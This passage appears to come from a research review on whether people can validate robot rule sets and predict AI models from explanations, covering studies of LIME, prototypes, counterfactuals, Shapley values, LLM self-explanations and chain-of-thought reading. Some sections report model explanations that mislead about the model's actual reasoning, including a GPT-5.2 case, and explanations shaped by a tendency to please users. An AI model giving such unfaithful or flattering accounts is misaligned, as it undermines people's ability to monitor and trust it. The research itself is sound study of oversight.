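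The same mistake was also the most common in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025). About 254 people had used this online tutor, and 23% of their 2,261 answers were wrong. When an answer is wrong, the tutor shows a concrete example of why, and it gives more practice on the mistakes a person keeps making. The paper has no before-and-after test of whether this helps.

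The format of the rules may matter more when people write them. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people wrote more accurate rules by filling in ready-made patterns than by using linear temporal logic.

An older study, *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014), included a task closer to validation. It tested 25 students near the end of a course on Z, a notation for describing software. They correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about if-then statements, and only 63% of those about operations whose rules did not cover every situation. Even with training, they found it harder to notice gaps in a specification than to read what it stated.

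The high scores on single sequences therefore don't contradict the low scores on validation. The people who got the high scores had more training and an easier task, and we can't say how much of the gap is due to each. In the second robot study, the same people did both tasks, which allows a partial check. In the group with feedback, the software accepted 398 of the 506 routes people submitted (79%). It seems unlikely that a route would obey several rules by luck, so most participants probably understood much of what the rules required, but they still got a third of the validation questions wrong.

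This suggests letting software find the important routes and having people judge them one at a time. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes this approach. The software keeps several formulas that fit the user's answers so far, finds a sequence of events that one formula allows and another forbids, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. In one example, the user rejects a sequence in which a robot picks up an object twice and then makes a delivery. The user doesn't have to read formulas or think of unusual cases, but does have to know what the robot should do in them.

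### Teaching people how a robot behaves

People might also do better if they learned from mistakes. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with 39 people and two simulated robots. A policy is the set of rules for what a robot does in each situation. One robot delivered packages on a small grid, where mud was penalised and charging stations were rewarded. The screen showed these as plain coloured shapes, so participants had to work out their value by watching the robot.

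Participants watched the robot take its best route on several maps, then predicted its route on new ones and received corrections. One group only made predictions, and a second also explained them. The third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. Narayan chose these wrong routes from mistakes people had often made in an earlier study.

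The three groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards and on a second test one to one and a half days later. Between the two tests, both groups that gave explanations improved slightly on average, while the group that gave none got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember a policy. But only 30 people returned for the second test, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

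*Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026), a larger study of 155 undergraduates learning logic, did find a benefit. It compared three kinds of example. Students who worked with faulty examples and students who were guided through examples both did better on the final test than those who passively read correct ones. The faulty examples helped students who already knew a lot, while the guided ones helped those who knew less. If the same is true of people checking a robot's rules, faulty examples may not suit beginners.

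Narayan's participants were also learning to predict rather than to validate. The robot would never take the wrong routes they studied. To practice validation, they would need to study routes that the robot might well take but that nobody wants, like the one past the guard at step 24.

### From grid games to real robots

Real robots could be harder to validate than the ones in these games, because their surroundings move, their rules are longer, and the people responsible for them may disagree about what counts as safe. But the people who check them might know the machine well, have days instead of minutes, and be able to run simulations. They could also lose their jobs over a bad approval, whereas participants only missed out on a small payment. Siu and colleagues therefore don't treat 45% as an estimate of how people would perform at work.

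Participants also didn't know from experience how often the rule sets were sound. An inspector who has approved a hundred good rule sets may expect the next to be good too, which could strengthen any bias towards approval, while one who remembers a recent accident may be more suspicious.

Each of the two robot studies took place in a single session, and few of the participants had much experience with formal methods. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They may be better at this task than experts in logic, because they are used to asking what a set of rules would let someone get away with.

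## Do explanations make a model easier to predict?

Unlike the small models and short rule sets discussed so far, most AI systems are too large to show in full, so developers often provide an explanation of each output instead. Since at least 2018, researchers have tested whether these explanations help people predict what a system will do. Most kinds have made little or no measurable difference.

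### How three kinds of explanation work

LIME, one of the best-known methods, fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs near a single case. Hase and Bansal used it on a neural network that labels lines from film reviews as positive or negative. The network labelled one line positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." To explain an output like this, LIME takes four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the line, for example by leaving out different words.
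2. Run the network on each copy and record the probability it gives to "positive".
3. Find the weighted sum that best reproduces those probabilities, with a weight for each word and a fixed starting value.
4. Show the person the words with the largest weights.

For this line, the starting value and the weights of "funny" and "moment" added up to 1.04, while "sucks" had a weight of −0.23. That leaves 0.81, well on the positive side. But these weights only describe how the network treats lines similar to this one. LIME would fit a new sum to the next review, where the same word could have a different weight.

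Another approach is to show a similar past case. Hase and Bansal built a network that makes its decisions this way. It converts each review into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and it stores 40 typical positions, called prototypes, for each label. The similarity between a review and a prototype depends on the distance *d* between them:

Similarity = exp(−*d*²)

A label's score is the highest similarity among its prototypes, and the network picks the label with the higher score. If the nearest positive prototype is 0.3 away and the nearest negative one is 0.8 away, the scores are 0.91 and 0.53, so the network labels the review positive. The explanation shows the past review that matched best, along with any words that contributed much to the match. For the line about the funny moment, the best match was a review that called another film "a perfectly acceptable widget".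 This comparison determined the output, whereas a LIME explanation is an approximation. However, people can't see the map, so they may not know why the network places two reviews close together.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the case that would flip the output. For Ben, the invented loan applicant whom the bank refused, that could be an extra 5,000 of income. Hase and Bansal's version makes many altered copies of a case, keeps those that get the opposite label, and picks the one with the fewest changes, breaking ties by choosing the copy closest to the original in the network's internal representation. It then makes the changes one at a time and shows how close each one brings the output to flipping. People learn one way to get a different output, but there may be many others.

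Hase and Bansal also tested Anchor, which finds an if-then rule that makes a particular output very likely, and a composite of all four methods.

### A controlled test with students

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked with either film reviews or census records. For the census records, a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants did a second session with different data and a different method. In total, Hase and Bansal analysed 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

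Both tests had two rounds of predictions. In the forward test, participants saw their 16 worked examples again between the rounds, this time with explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw explanations of the original cases during the second round.

This design avoided four flaws that can make explanations look more useful than they are. Some earlier researchers had asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations covered. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the output, so people could read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal tested people on different cases from the ones they had explained.

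People can also learn about a model from examples alone, so everyone made a round of predictions before seeing any explanations. The even split between the model's right and wrong outputs kept people from scoring well by just giving the true answer. Everyone also had to predict every case, because if people could skip the difficult ones, an explanation that was useful for only a few cases would get a misleadingly good score.

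The table shows how many percentage points each method added to participants' accuracy. The first two columns group the predictions by type of data, and the last two group the same predictions by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
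| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Smallest change | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only those from LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Even these estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for prototypes. The other methods may have had benefits of several points that the study was too small to confirm.

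The two positive results could also be luck. The table contains 20 comparisons, so about one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation worked. The study also had no group that went through the examples a second time without explanations, so practice might account for part of any gain. Practice can't have helped much, though, because several methods produced no gain.

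If LIME's benefit is real, it may have appeared only on the census records because every record has the same features. Someone who learns that education matters a lot for one person can use this when predicting the model's decision about the next. But learning the weight of "funny" in one review doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The ratings were also a poor guide to which methods helped. On the census records, people rated the composite 5.1 out of 7 on average, the second-highest score, though it added only 0.3 points to their accuracy.

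Individual cases show what a useful explanation needs to contain. In one counterfactual question, the researchers changed "sucks" to "bothers" and made a few other edits to the line about the funny moment. LIME had assigned most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", and both words were still there, so people could reasonably expect the label to stay positive. They got three of six answers right before seeing LIME or prototype explanations and five of six afterwards.

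Another question involved the line "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", and the label flipped to negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive label likely, but the rule did not cover text without that word. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, which suggested that changing three of them would hardly matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

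### Learning from examples instead

People can learn to predict a model without any explanation if they see enough of its outputs. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a model that answers questions about images. The model had some quirks. For example, it tended to answer "no" when asked whether it was raining, whatever the picture showed, and when asked the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole scene.

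The 280 participants each saw one question paired with 100 images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. After each of the first 50 images, some groups learned what the model had done.

On the last 50 images, where nobody got feedback, people who had received this feedback earlier predicted the model's exact answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those who hadn't. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so the group given feedback had learned more than a single default answer. When people predicted whether the model would succeed or fail, feedback raised their accuracy from 62.7% to about 76%. Always predicting success would have scored 58.3%.

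Three kinds of explanation made no significant difference, whether or not people also got feedback. One was a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were heatmaps of the parts of the image that most affected the output, and one of them also marked words in the question. Most groups that saw explanations had them on the screen during the test. Hase and Bansal later criticised this arrangement because it can give the answer away. That should have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

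Some explanations contained little useful information, which was part of the problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's failures from its top five confidence levels, and it was right only 61.4% of the time. A program that used one type of heatmap together with the question reached 73.1%, so the heatmaps did contain clues. But the programs learned from far more than 50 images, and people may not be able to find the same patterns by eye. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

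### Predicting a model and manipulating it

In their study of genuine and fake hotel reviews, described earlier, Arora and colleagues gave people much more practice. Seeing a simple model's weights still made no significant difference to how well people predicted its labels.

The study also tested whether people could use what they had learned. Participants had three minutes to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its label, without changing the opinion the review expressed. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but couldn't add a complaint about the staff. They saw explanations only during practice, and a test review followed every two practice reviews.

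The researchers repeated the study with BERT, a neural network for language. Along with LIME, they used integrated gradients, which measures how strongly each word affects the output as a blank text gradually changes into the actual review. They also trained a simple weighted sum to imitate BERT, and showed people that model's word weights. It matched BERT's output on 88% of reviews. The last group also saw a list of the 20 words most associated with each label.

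| Explanation during practice | Correct predictions of BERT's label | Test reviews whose label people flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the simple imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and a list of words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. But people who had seen the list of words flipped BERT's label with their edits about two and a half times as often as people who had seen no explanation, even though the list was no longer on the screen. Around one in five of their edits involved a word from the list.

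This makes sense if people learned what individual words do but not how they add up. Someone who knows that a word makes a review look fake can expect the model to rate the review as less fake when that word is removed. To predict the label, they would also need to know the review's starting total, which depends on every word in it. The list also applied to all reviews, while LIME's weights applied to one review at a time.

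Inattention probably doesn't explain the poor predictions. Participants made roughly half of their first edits in the most highlighted fifth of the words, so they were looking at the highlights.

The benefit was less certain for the simple model. During practice, people flipped 36.7% of labels if they had seen the model's weights and 8.2% if they hadn't. In the test, the two groups flipped about the same number, but edits by those who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by an estimated 2.9 points more (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 6.0).

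### Would more accurate explanations help?

LIME and many heatmaps only approximate a model, so people might predict badly because the explanations are wrong. Baer and colleagues tested this by creating an AI whose decisions depended on a known part of a graph. Their 200 participants saw heatmaps that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that part.

People predicted the AI less accurately with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with the perfect ones. They did no worse with 55% than with 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Heatmap accuracy therefore matters, but small improvements to an explanation may make no difference to the person using it. The people who stayed near chance even with perfect heatmaps knew exactly where the AI's decision came from, but they still had to work out which pattern in that part of the graph led to which answer.

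The content of an explanation might matter more than its accuracy. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation for house prices. One gave a single changed value for a feature, as in the example of Ben's income, and the other gave a range of values. Some of the 236 participants instead saw feature importance scores or no explanation.

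When participants could see the AI's prediction, those who were also shown ranges estimated the true price of a house more accurately than those who saw no explanation. This task tested whether explanations improve decisions made with an AI, which is a separate question from whether they make the AI easier to predict. When participants then had to predict the AI's price for new houses without any help, none of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as superior to the other explanations, but the types of explanation didn't differ significantly even in the first task.

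Counterfactual explanations may also confuse people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan applications, participants understood the information from the AI less well with counterfactual explanations than with only the AI's output. Eleven participants called similar past applications easy and quick to compare, while 11 said they lacked detail or were hard to trust fully.

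### When a language model explains itself

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to use than weights or heatmaps. The explanation can be step-by-step reasoning written before the answer (a chain of thought) or a justification written afterwards.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) gave 28 people the two-phase test described earlier. They predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then with it.

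The explanations raised people's average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The effect of explanations depended on how the question had changed. They helped most when background facts had been added to the original question, raising accuracy from 76% to 82%. When a language model had written the changed question, the effect was between −2 and +1 points. People did worst on questions that reversed an assumption, such as asking about a French president instead of a French king. Explanations raised their accuracy on these from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% they could expect from guessing.

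Participants' comments suggest why explanations sometimes worked. One participant read that a national program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and correctly concluded that the model would not answer that every student was guaranteed lunch. The eligibility requirement in the explanation also answered the changed question. But in another case, the model had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would answer that police work is dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

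Other studies from 2026 found larger benefits, but they used language models instead of people to make the predictions. The largest of these studies, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations from 18 models, including several of the most advanced at the time. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to quit. Five other language models then tried to predict the first models' answers for real cases that differed from the original ones in at most two features.

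Explanations from every model made these predictions more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement this represented:

Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the normalized gain is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A score of 100% was not possible for every model, because some give different answers when asked the same question again. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

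Some explanations were seriously misleading. After reading the explanation, all five predictors got the answer wrong 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader relying on that principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

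Mayne and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the explanations reveal something about how models decide. To check this, they replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain, and the replacements gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the question, or from reasons that many models share, and only a little from a model's knowledge of itself.

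*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, supports the same conclusion. Its models answered questions about short passages of text. Their chains of thought improved another model's predictions of their answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications written afterwards added only 3 to 4. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, and still improved predictions of other models' answers by 18 points on average. A chain of thought can show that the passage doesn't contain the answer, for instance, which helps to predict any model that read the same passage.

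The same study compared ways of pointing to the evidence. Naming the most influential sentence helped by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When a language model rewrote the evidence as more fluent prose, the benefit fell to about 2 points, so a more fluent explanation can be less informative.

These benefits may not carry over to people. In the January study, the software predictors gained 15 to 32 points on average, while the human participants gained 2. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can work without using the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, partly because they can reflect a tendency to please the user. Such an explanation could still help someone predict the model, but it would be weak evidence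 of what caused the answer.

### Can people follow a model's written reasoning?

Many recent models write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and researchers have proposed reading it to monitor what a model is doing. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

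They took reasoning texts from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, that had solved simple school math problems. To find the dependencies, they used the following procedure:

1. Choose a target sentence in the reasoning.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave everything else in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again, always choosing its most likely next word so that chance plays no part.
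4. Have another language model rate how similar the new sentence is to the original, from 0 to 10.

A score of 2 or less meant the target depended on the deleted sentence, and a score of 8 or more meant it didn't. The researchers left out anything in between. They checked 200 of the sentences by hand and agreed with all the ratings.

Each of the 80 participants answered 50 questions based on these results. They saw the problem and the reasoning up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed version would begin. All participants spoke English as a first language and had at least a bachelor's degree.

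Participants were right 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a background in science nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but the most popular choice was correct on only 40% of these.

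The average combines two very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen's. Random guessing would rarely produce a score as low as 20.9% over so many responses. People may have looked for something in Qwen's text that seemed important but wasn't what the deletion test measured.

### Is deleting one sentence a fair test?

One example question shows how someone could choose the wrong sentence. James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model must work out the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the marked sentences restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and someone looking for the source of the number would probably choose it. But the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find".

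Deleting the sentence with the number had no effect, presumably because the number also appears in the problem. The same thing happens whenever a text repeats itself. Suppose a model writes "16 students remain" and later "so we have 16 left", then calculates a quarter of 16. Removing either sentence changes nothing because the other is still there, so by this test the calculation depends on neither. This is a serious limitation because reasoning texts often restate facts.

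The test can also count a change of order or wording as a change in the reasoning. Without the remark about breaking things down, the model may well have stated the length of a sprint one sentence later. In another question, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model instead began to multiply 16 by 0.25, which is an equivalent calculation. Because the model always wrote its most likely next word, a tiny shift between two almost equally likely openings could also produce a different sentence.

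Indirect influence is also missing. An early sentence may lead to a middle one, which leads to the target. Removing the early sentence may not change the target if the middle one stays. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that looking for a single direct dependency simplifies how reasoning works.

The participants knew exactly what the test measured. The instructions were to identify the sentence whose absence would change the target, and the hint showed them how. Their scores are therefore good evidence that people can't predict what deleting a sentence will do. Anyone who concludes from a model's reasoning that "it wrote this because of that" is making a similar causal claim, and should be less confident about it.

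The results are weaker evidence that people misunderstand the argument in the text. A participant could follow the math perfectly and still not guess that the next sentence depended on "Hmm". A fairer test of whether people understand the argument would change the content of a sentence instead of deleting it. For example, the researchers could change 60 metres to 70 everywhere it appeared, see which later steps changed, and ask people to predict those changes.

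*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) used a different method and got results closer to what a human reader might expect. It measured attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier word contributes as a model writes the next one. When models got math problems right, their attention during the final answer was concentrated on the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusions. People might have scored better if Levy and colleagues had defined importance by attention, though a word can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer.

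How closely the text matches the computation behind it limits what even a perfect reader can learn. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school math problems paired with reasoning from unrelated problems. The models still correctly answered 82% of problems similar to their training examples, but never produced a valid chain of steps. They may have done useful reasoning internally, but a reader would have learned very little from the written steps about how they reached their answers.

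## Why is a single decision hard to understand, and why do people think they understand it?

When people read GPT-4's explanations of its answers, they became much more confident about predicting its next answer but hardly more accurate. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people learn so little from one decision and why they overestimate what they have learned. More than one can apply to the same person.

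### One decision fits many rules

The bank in the earlier example refused a loan to Ben, who earns 30,000 and has missed one payment. Suppose the bank tells him that the missed payment was the reason. This is true under the bank's weighted sum, because he would have got the loan with a clean record. But it would be just as true if the bank used a much cruder rule that refused everyone who had ever missed a payment.

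The two rules give different results for the next applicant, Dana, who earns 60,000 and has also missed one payment. Her weighted sum is 12 − 3 = 9, so she gets a loan under that rule but not under the crude one. Someone who knows only Ben's case can't predict Dana's, however carefully they think about it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory.

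Some explanations narrow down the possible rules more than others. "You would have got the loan with a clean record" fits both rules, but "You would have got it with an income of 35,000" rules out the crude one, because no income would have been enough under that rule.

The study by Slack and colleagues showed that people don't always do well even when they can see the full rule, so underdetermination is not the whole problem.

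### Too much to hold in mind

Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, has room for only a few items, about seven by the psychologist George Miller's well-known estimate. A display with many weights or rules could exceed that limit. Some results fit this idea, since people took longer over longer lists of rules and made more mistakes under time pressure.

The amount of information does not seem to be the main difficulty, though, since bigger models are not clearly harder to read. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed about half of their 200 participants a logistic regression with seven features and the other half a decision tree that used three. The two groups did about equally well on questions about their model. The comparison was imperfect, since a formula and a tree differ in more than size. But the apartment-price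 experiments also found no strong effect of the number of features on whether people noticed a mistake. Limited memory explains slow work and slips in arithmetic better than it explains the failure to see that something is wrong.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Xuan and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people notice what an explanation does *not* cover. Their models predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

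- the model itself, as a formula or a tree
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person would change as two features varied
- a counterfactual for one person's result

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, one about something the explanation showed and one about something it left out. For example, the bar chart showed how much body mass index and insulin mattered, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk. So when a statement claimed that higher values would raise the risk, the right answer was "cannot infer".

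| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so with three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising what was missing. All the explanations were exactly faithful to the models, so inaccuracy can't be the reason people did badly.

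Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are the most likely to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. People were significantly better at seeing the limits of counterfactuals than those of the map or the chart. But in the regression, they were not significantly worse at seeing the limits of the map and the chart than those of the model itself, which they found much harder to read.

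People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had read too much into an explanation. Those who read too much into the importance chart or the model were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell. For the map and the counterfactual, the two groups' confidence did not differ significantly.

The test may exaggerate the problem. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to all the questions about missing information and only those, so anyone who avoided it because it felt like giving up would have got them all wrong. (People checking robots' rules may have been similarly reluctant to say "no".) Some of the statements were also plausible. Most people have heard that a high body mass index is bad for health, and a model trained on medical records may well have learned this, so "true" was a reasonable guess even though the chart didn't support it.

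### Assuming that the system thinks as we do

People who fill a gap this way use their own beliefs to guess how the model behaves. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. They showed people photographs and asked which of two labels a neural network had chosen for each one, such as "barn" or "flagpole". The network had mislabelled two-thirds of the photographs.

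If people always knew the right label and expected the network to output it, they would predict all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. The 76 people who saw no explanations came fairly close to this pattern, predicting 85% of the network's correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Overall, they were right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

Another possible reason for this pattern is that people expected the network to be right. For an easy photograph, expecting the network to be right and expecting it to agree with you lead to the same prediction. Yang and colleagues also found that when people were familiar with the things in the photographs, they did better on the network's correct answers and worse on its mistakes. They take this as further evidence of projection, but people who merely trusted the network would show the same pattern, because they would know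 the right label only for familiar things.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average when acting for a human user. Their predictions were strongly correlated with their own choices. Trust in the AI's accuracy can't easily explain this correlation, because there is no correct number of tokens to give away.

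He and colleagues describe the predictions with a formula:

Predicted AI choice = *ρ* × own choice + (1 − *ρ*) × average person's choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average person's choice)

Here *ρ* measures how much people project their own preferences, and *r* measures how fully they account for the difference between the AI and the average person. Suppose you would give away 10 tokens, the average person would give 30 and the AI would give 50. With *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1, you would correctly predict 50. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, you would predict 5 + 15 + 4 = 24. The data ruled out both *ρ* = 0 and *r* = 1, so people projected their own preferences and also expected the AI to be more like the average person than it was.

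Participants had recently answered the same questions themselves, which may have strengthened the effect. The effect isn't specific to AI, though. When another 300 people predicted other participants' choices, they projected their own preferences to a similar degree. Their predictions were still much more accurate than those about AI, presumably because other people really are more like them than AI is.

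### How projection affects the reading of an explanation

If people start from their own view of a case, an explanation has to move them away from it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for how far it does so. They studied heatmaps for a network that labels photographs. According to the theory, people compare the heatmap with the one they would draw themselves to justify each label:

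Belief in a label after the heatmap ∝ belief before × exp(−*λ* × (1 − similarity))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *λ* controls how quickly belief falls as the two heatmaps become less alike. Suppose a person is 80% sure that the network said "barn" and gives "flagpole" 20%. The heatmap highlights a thin pole on the roof. Its similarity to what the person would highlight is 0.3 for a barn and 0.8 for a flagpole. If *λ* is 5, the person's belief in "flagpole" rises from 20% to about 75%.

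To test the theory, the researchers asked one group to outline the parts of each photograph they thought mattered for a label. Other people predicted the network's labels, with or without heatmaps. The theory's predictions for the 89 photographs correlated strongly with people's answers (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the rankings are identical).

The theory also implies that a heatmap can mislead people when the network relies on details that no person would use. An accurate heatmap of such details doesn't match what people associate with either label, so it does little to help readers choose between them.

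In the 2021 experiment, heatmaps together with carefully chosen example photographs raised people's accuracy on the network's mistakes from 33% to 44%, but lowered their accuracy on its correct answers from 85% to 79%. People had become more likely to expect a mistake, even when the network was right. Their overall accuracy still rose from 50% to 55% because the network was wrong about two-thirds of the photographs. If the network had been right nine times out of ten, the same changes would have lowered people's overall accuracy from about 80% to 75%.

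### The illusion of explanatory depth

None of this would matter so much if people knew how little they had understood. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people often don't, even with everyday objects. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
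2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the thing worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

After people tried to explain how everyday devices work, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, the plots of films or procedures such as cooking pasta.

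People may think they understand something because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who can pair a phone with a speaker may feel that they understand Bluetooth. Being able to name a thing's main parts can create the same feeling, and many AI explanations are little more than a list of named parts with a number beside each.

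Gaviria and Corredor tested whether keeping people's memory busy makes the illusion worse. While rating their understanding of historical events, some of their 255 students had to remember harder patterns and syllables under time pressure. This had no direct effect on the illusion. But students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, and those who did better on a test of analytical thinking showed a smaller one. The link with memory came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

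### Testing the illusion with Shapley values

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted this procedure for AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Their explanations used Shapley values, which take the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and assign each feature of the case a share of that difference.

Suppose a model estimates that the average applicant has a 32% risk of failing to repay a loan. For one applicant, Ben, the estimate is 40% based on his income alone, 50% based on his missed payment alone, and 70% based on both. The missed payment adds 18 points if it is included before income and 30 points if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 24. Income adds 8 or 20 points, so its Shapley value is 14. Adding both values to the average applicant's risk gives Ben's estimate, 32 + 24 + 14 = 70.

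The explanation looks complete because the numbers always add up, but "24 points for the missed payment" doesn't show that a missed payment matters more when income is low. Another applicant's missed payment could be worth a quite different number of points.

Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with the model's risk estimate for each. Coloured cells showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could call up other requests or invent an applicant to see what the model would predict. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and another 107 took part online without supervision.

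The table shows how participants rated their own understanding, from 1 to 7, at each stage.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

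The explanations made the online group feel they understood more. But by the end, 72% of that group and 63% of the supervised group had lowered their ratings. The online group's final average was even lower than its rating before it saw any explanations.

The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. That is only about 16% and 13% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. But the marking was strict, because six of the questions required participants to choose the right one of five risk bands, and an adjacent band counted as wrong. Their answers were about one band out on average, so many had a rough idea of how the model behaved.

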